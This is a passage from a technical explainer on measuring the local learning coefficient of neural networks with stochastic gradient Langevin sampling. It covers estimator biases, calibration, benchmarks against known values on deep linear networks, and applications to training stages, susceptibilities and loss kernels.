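If the loss were completely flat, each weight would have a variance of 1/γ around its trained value. Entropy-SGD's inner loop has the same form, but its γ corresponds to γT here. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) write the update with a step size ε = 2ηT, so their step sizes look very small.

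### Measuring a minimum by its volume

Take all weight settings near w0 whose loss is less than ε above L(w0), and call their volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a positive integer that often equals 1. The formula comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Strictly, the definition uses the expected loss on new data, which the training loss approaches as N grows.

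At a quadratic minimum, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. Its half-width in a direction of curvature h is sqrt(2ε/h). With d directions, the volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant c. If the loss instead grows as the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the width there is proportional to ε^(1/4), and that direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing. A degenerate minimum therefore has an LLC below d/2.

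The weights' contributions to the LLC do not always add up. Lau and colleagues give the example L = w₁²·w₂⁴, whose LLC at the origin is 1/4, the smaller of the values that w₁² and w₂⁴ would have separately.

The LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. In the earlier two-weight network, for example, the loss has different curvatures at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the LLC is 1/2 at both because at each point one direction changes the loss and the other follows the curve of perfect fits.

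The LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a point in the low-loss region each time a small tolerance ε is halved, because this shrinks the region's volume by a factor of 2^λ.

### From volume to an average loss

Counting volume directly is impossible in millions of dimensions, but the average sampled loss contains the same exponent. Let E be the excess loss L(w) − L(w0). If V(E) is proportional to E^λ, the volume per unit of excess loss is proportional to E^(λ−1). Sampling at temperature T multiplies this by exp(−E/T), so E has a density proportional to

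E^(λ−1)·exp(−E/T)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λT. The estimator is therefore

λ̂ = (average sampled loss − L(w0)) / T

The standard temperature is T = log N/N, which is log N times the posterior temperature. At this temperature, N times the average loss over the sampled weights equals N·L(w0) + λ·log N. These two terms also dominate the model's free energy, which is the negative log of the integral of exp(−N·L) over the neighbourhood.

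With N = 1,000,000 examples, T is 0.0000138. An average excess loss of 0.001 then gives an LLC of about 72, the same amount that 144 ordinary quadratic directions would add. For a network with ten million weights and an ordinary quadratic minimum, the LLC would be five million and the average excess loss about 69.

The gamma distribution has a standard deviation of T·sqrt(λ), so an estimate from one sample has a random error of about 8.5 when the LLC is 72. Averaging a hundred independent samples reduces the error to 0.85. An error in L(w0) can distort the estimate more because every sample shares it. If single-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, measuring L(w0) on a separate batch of 500 examples gives an error of about 0.045, which shifts the estimate by more than 3,000. Lau and colleagues' pseudocode avoids this by computing L(w0) on the full dataset.

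### The bias from localisation

The localising term keeps the chain near w0 but also hides flat directions. In a direction of curvature h, the sampled variance is T/(h + γT) instead of T/h. The average excess loss is h/2 times this variance, so the direction adds

h / (2(h + γT))

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 if h is much larger than γT, and close to zero if h is much smaller. The following values are for N = 1,000,000 and T = log N/N.

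| Curvature h | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Spread of a weight in a flat direction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the drawback of a small γ. Trained weights often have a typical size of about 0.05, so with γ = 1, flat weights can move 20 times that far. Setting γ = 10,000 keeps them close but removes most directions with curvature below 0.1 from the count. If all curvatures are far below γT, the estimate is tr(H)/(2γT), which measures the total curvature rather than the number of directions.

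Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive the same formula and apply it to the language model Pythia-1B. They computed the curvature spectra of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers. The spectra had no gap between steep and flat directions, so there was no natural cutoff for counting steep directions. Lowering γT a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, raised the quadratic estimate about 15-fold.

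### Run length also localises

A short run has a similar bias, because a chain that starts at w0 needs time to spread. After k small steps, and without localisation, a direction of curvature h adds

½·(1 − exp(−2ηhk))

This effect can be large, as in Lau and colleagues' measurements of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, which used γ = 1, ε = 0.0000002 and 3,000 steps. At T = log N/N with 50,000 images, η is about 0.00046, and by the end of the run a direction of curvature 0.1 adds only 0.12, compared with the 0.499 it would add under localisation alone.

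Over the same 3,000 steps, flat weights move only about 0.024, so the short run confines them about as tightly as γ = 1,700 would. Changing γ from 1 to 10 in such a run would hardly affect the estimate, but this stability would not show that the chain had reached equilibrium.

Mini-batch noise, the main problem with ordinary learning rates, has little effect here. With batches of 2,048 and C = 1, it raises the temperature by about 0.05%.

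### Calibrating a run

The following procedure combines Lau and colleagues' advice with the two biases above.

1. Fix T and compute L(w0) on the full dataset. Every network in a comparison should use the same T.
2. Try step sizes about three times apart and values of γ about ten times apart, with several chains at each setting. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases.
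3. Plot the estimate against η. Very small steps give low estimates because the chain has not spread out, and very large ones give high estimates or make the loss overflow. Choose a step size from the flat stretch between them.
4. Lengthen the run until the loss trace is level, discard everything before that point, and then double the run. A slow rise means that the estimate is still too low.
5. Repeat the chosen setting at a larger and a smaller γ. If the estimate keeps changing, report it together with γT instead of presenting one value as the LLC.

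To choose the step size, Lau and colleagues also recommend calculating how often a Metropolis–Hastings test would accept the moves, without rejecting any, and aiming for 90–95%. An acceptance rate below this range calls for a smaller step, although their text says the opposite.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used typical settings, with ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01 chosen from an "elbow" in a sweep and from loss traces. It ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and set the temperature to 1/30, which is far above log N/N for a large dataset. Practitioners choose temperatures other than log N/N because the sampler behaves better, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains. But at T = 1/30, an estimate of 72 means that the average loss is 2.4 above L(w0), so the samples include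 much worse networks and no longer describe the immediate neighbourhood.

The main difficulty is that the true learning coefficient is usually unknown. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this makes convergence hard to judge and tuning demanding. Its algorithm finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, which provides test cases for new code. For example, a sampler that fails to return 1/4 for w₁²·w₂⁴ at low temperature needs fixing before anyone uses it on a network.

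### When w0 is not a minimum

An LLC can't be negative, but its estimate can. Suppose the minimum in a direction of curvature h lies a distance δ from w0. With weak localisation, the chain settles around that minimum, and the direction adds

½ − hδ²/(2T)

The second term is the loss that the chain can still remove, divided by T. At T = 0.0000138, if the chain finds weights with a loss 0.001 lower, the estimate falls by 72. A moderately positive estimate can therefore also be wrong, because a large positive part and a large negative part may nearly cancel.

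If estimates are negative or the loss trace falls below L(w0), the simplest remedy is to train further at a low learning rate and measure the new endpoint. Weight decay can cause the same problem, since a network trained with it sits at a minimum of the penalised loss rather than the data loss. Lau and colleagues mention a smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ as other remedies, but each can also stop the chain from exploring enough. Raising T shrinks the negative term but makes the chain sample a wider region.

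Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely minima, and training them further would defeat the purpose. Ji and colleagues instead use a different loss for them, the average relative entropy between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the perturbed network. This loss is never negative and is zero at w0, so w0 is an exact minimum. It measures how tightly the weights determine the network's current predictions, correct or not.

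### A benchmark with known answers

Deep linear networks are useful for testing samplers because mathematicians have worked out their LLCs. Many combinations of weight matrices give the same product, so the minima are degenerate. Lau and colleagues found that SGLD estimates closely followed the theoretical values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, they compared the estimates at randomly generated weights with the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, and the LLC at any particular solution may be higher.

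Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty in *From Global to Local* by generating two kinds of perfect solution with exactly known LLCs. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate, and a formula gives their LLC even in very large networks. The largest special networks had 2 to 40 layers, each 500 to 3,000 units wide, and about 100 million parameters. "Generic" solutions are less degenerate on average, but finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 parameters.

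They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size;
- an Adam-like SGLD, which also averages recent gradients;
- SGHMC, the sampler with momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction during the run to hold the temperature steady.

Each test drew 100 problems with N = 1,000,000 examples. The samplers used batches of 500, γ = 1 and T = log N/N. They took 50,000 steps, and the estimates used only the last 5,000. The main measure was the relative error, (true LLC − estimate)/true LLC. The paper plots these errors but doesn't tabulate them, so the comparison here is qualitative.

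| Sampler | Small networks, special solutions | Small networks, generic solutions | Large networks, special solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with high variance | Accurate | Accurate on average only where many runs failed |
| RMSProp SGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, with low variance | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| Adam-like SGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, with low variance | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
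| SGHMC | Good | Good, with lower variance | Less accurate and more sensitive to step size |
| SGNHT | Good | Good, with lower variance | Less accurate and more sensitive to step size |

RMSProp and Adam-like SGLD had the best combination of average error and variance at one million and ten million parameters. Their lead was smaller at 100 million. At 100,000 parameters the differences were unclear, and in the small networks SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. The evidence for preconditioning applies to large networks at their most degenerate solutions. Nobody knows whether it also holds at generic solutions in large networks, because the exact LLCs are too hard to compute.

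Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp SGLD to the Adam-like version because its failures are easier to notice. When the step is too large, RMSProp SGLD produces estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2 and large spikes in the loss. The Adam-like version degrades gradually, and its loss traces may look normal.

The run-length bias probably explains plain SGLD's low estimates, because with a single step size the samples may not spread out along the flatter directions within 50,000 steps. Larger steps did not help much at special solutions and caused more runs to fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the preconditioned samplers' overestimates. These samplers omit the correction for a preconditioner that changes during the run, which might contribute.

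Many applications only need to know which of two networks has the higher LLC. The two preconditioned samplers ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some step sizes too small to estimate the LLC accurately.

### From linear networks to real ones

No theorem yet explains why these local estimates work. Deep linear networks violate the growth conditions in the usual convergence proofs. Watanabe's theorem shows that the estimator approaches the right value as N grows, but it assumes exact samples from a bounded region, and the Gaussian localising term has no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian term gives the same LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. A central open question, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland, is what determines the region a chain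 effectively covers. The ResNet18 calculation above suggests that run length is a major factor.

In linear networks, the LLC is also always half the local codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the local dimension of the set of perfect solutions. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, L = w⁴ has one parameter and a single solution, so half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. The linear-network benchmark doesn't include minima of this kind, so a sampler could pass all of it and still handle them badly.

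Two tests with non-linear networks are encouraging but provide weaker evidence. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a Langevin sampler that uses full gradients and an accept-reject step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets. This suggests that using mini-batches and omitting the accept-reject step did little harm to SGLD's estimates. But both chains started at the same weights and used the same step size, so they could share a bias due to the length of the run.

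Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of one attention head in a small language model with four attention layers. RMSProp SGLD produced similar curves over training at different step sizes and fewer spikes in the loss, while plain SGLD was inconsistent. Preconditioning therefore made the estimates more stable, but their accuracy could not be checked because the true LLC was unknown.

### Following a network through training

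The most common use of the LLC is to look for stages in training. The idea comes from the Bayesian free energy, N·L(w0) + λ·log N. With little data, a simple solution with a higher loss can have the lower free energy, but as N grows, a more complex solution with a lower loss becomes the one with the lower free energy. If the second solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 20 higher, the switch comes at about N = 20,000. Gradient descent is a different process, so experiments have to show whether it goes through similar stages.

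Lau and colleagues trained the image network ResNet18 with different settings, using five random seeds for each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This fits the earlier argument that mini-batch noise favours flat valleys. However, a 3,000-step chain is sensitive to curvature, so the lower estimates may reflect flatter minima rather than more degenerate ones.

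**Language models.** Lau and colleagues cite work by Hoogland and others that used LLC estimates to detect transitions in how transformers develop in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. Such studies usually compare the LLC with changes in behaviour, but Ji and colleagues compared it with a circuit, a set of components that they had identified independently by disabling parts of the network. They studied how Pythia-1B matches nested brackets, using all 154 released checkpoints.

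They first ran SGLD in the usual way. For a typical component, the LLC estimate over training had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a measure of how well the network tracked the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05. Both rose over training, but not at the same times, so this comparison gives little support for using the LLC to identify when a transition happened.

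The chains were also far from equilibrium. They took 160 steps for each head or feed-forward layer, and in about 90% of cases the loss was still rising over the last 60. Averaging only those last samples typically gave estimates 1.9 times as high as averaging the whole chain. The ranking of components barely changed, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two versions.

**Grokking.** A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether networks grok sooner when moving from memorising to generalising lowers their free energy more. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Larger drops in free energy went with earlier grokking, as predicted, but the fit was weak. In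 a second test, with 60 tiny networks that go through several transitions, the sign of the slope depended on how transitions were detected, and he called the result inconclusive.

The same paper shows how estimation bias can lead to a wrong interpretation. Polynomial regression has no degeneracy, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, but the estimates for it fell below half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada mistakenly suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval creates degeneracy by allowing different polynomials to agree there.

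Nearly flat directions explain the result better. With inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the tenth power of the input has an average square of about 0.00000005, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. The study used γ = 1 and 500 examples, which gives γT = 0.012 at the standard temperature. The localisation formula then removes this coefficient almost entirely, and a narrower interval removes more of them, as the experiment found. (Above degree 499, the 500 training examples also cannot determine all the coefficients.)

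His test of two-layer linear networks came closer to the theory. In theory, a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units has an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², about 13% lower.

**Reinforcement learning.** *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible. In a simple grid world, the goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. Over training, the agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the goal if possible, and finally went straight to the goal. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose, as the theory predicts. These results match the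 theory more clearly than the grokking results do, but they come from a very small environment. The proof also concerns a Bayesian posterior over policies, not the training algorithm.

### Is the estimate more than curvature?

Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings, their SGLD chains moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they localised the chain strongly enough to prevent this, it sampled little more than the Gaussian around w0. They therefore drew weights from a narrow Gaussian, kept only those that preserved the predictions, and weighted the samples by loss.

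Within this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At γT = 0.0001, the fourth-order part of the loss typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. A local measurement of this model therefore gives almost no information beyond its curvature spectrum, which can be computed without SGLD. This removes much of the LLC's appeal, since it was meant to describe degeneracy that curvature misses.

Estimates from the wider SGLD samples followed the development of the bracket-distance skill over training, which none of the local measures did. They may therefore be useful for monitoring training, but they describe how the network responds to large disturbances, so it is misleading to call them a local property of w0.

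Local geometry was still somewhat related to what the components do. In the final model, LLC estimates from a sampler with an accept-reject test had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of disabling each component. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

Another criticism concerns what a low LLC can explain. In 2023 Joar Skalse argued that it is circular to explain neural networks' preference for simple functions by a preference for low LLC. Lau and colleagues agree that the LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, not how complex the task is. Their example has a single weight:

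f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

If f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table, their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/16, so the model is biased towards the more complicated function. Realistic networks may behave differently because their weights define an algorithm instead of mixing ready-made functions, but this is a conjecture. LLC comparisons are safest between networks with the same architecture, data and sampler settings.

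### Susceptibilities and loss kernels

Local samples can also show which data a part of a network responds to. Choose a quantity φ(w) that describes one attention head, such as the loss when only that head's weights change. Then give one kind of token slightly more weight in the data, so that the loss becomes L + a·(ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token and a is small. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to a gives

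−Cov(φ, ℓ − L) / T

This is the susceptibility, up to a choice of scale. The covariance comes from samples of the original distribution, so one set of samples can be used to predict the response to many small changes in the data without retraining the network.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with three million parameters. This gives each token in its context 16 numbers, one per head, and a two-dimensional map of these numbers shows which tokens affect the heads in similar ways. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to find the tokens that most strongly involve the induction circuit, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. It then changes the weight of those tokens in the training data to influence how the circuit forms. This is a stronger test than drawing a map, because the circuit may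 not change as predicted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same method to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers, and runs localised SGLD on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Replacing the SGLD samples with Gaussian noise around w0 is a simple control that removes the loss gradient from the sampler. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tried this on a model with 32 components. The susceptibilities of different components were nearly identical under pure noise and differed more under SGLD, so the gradient adds information that helps tell the components apart. A Gaussian with the measured curvature would be a stricter control, because Ji and colleagues' results suggest that it might reproduce much of what a truly local sampler finds.

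Loss kernels apply the same idea to pairs of examples. The kernel is the covariance between two examples' losses over the local samples, and a high value means that the same weight changes tend to raise both losses. It can group examples that depend on shared parts of the network. Susceptibilities and loss kernels have no benchmark with known answers, and a sampler that gets the average loss right can still get these covariances wrong. The best available checks are to repeat the measurement with different seeds, step sizes and values of γ, and to test the measurement's predictions by retraining on changed data.
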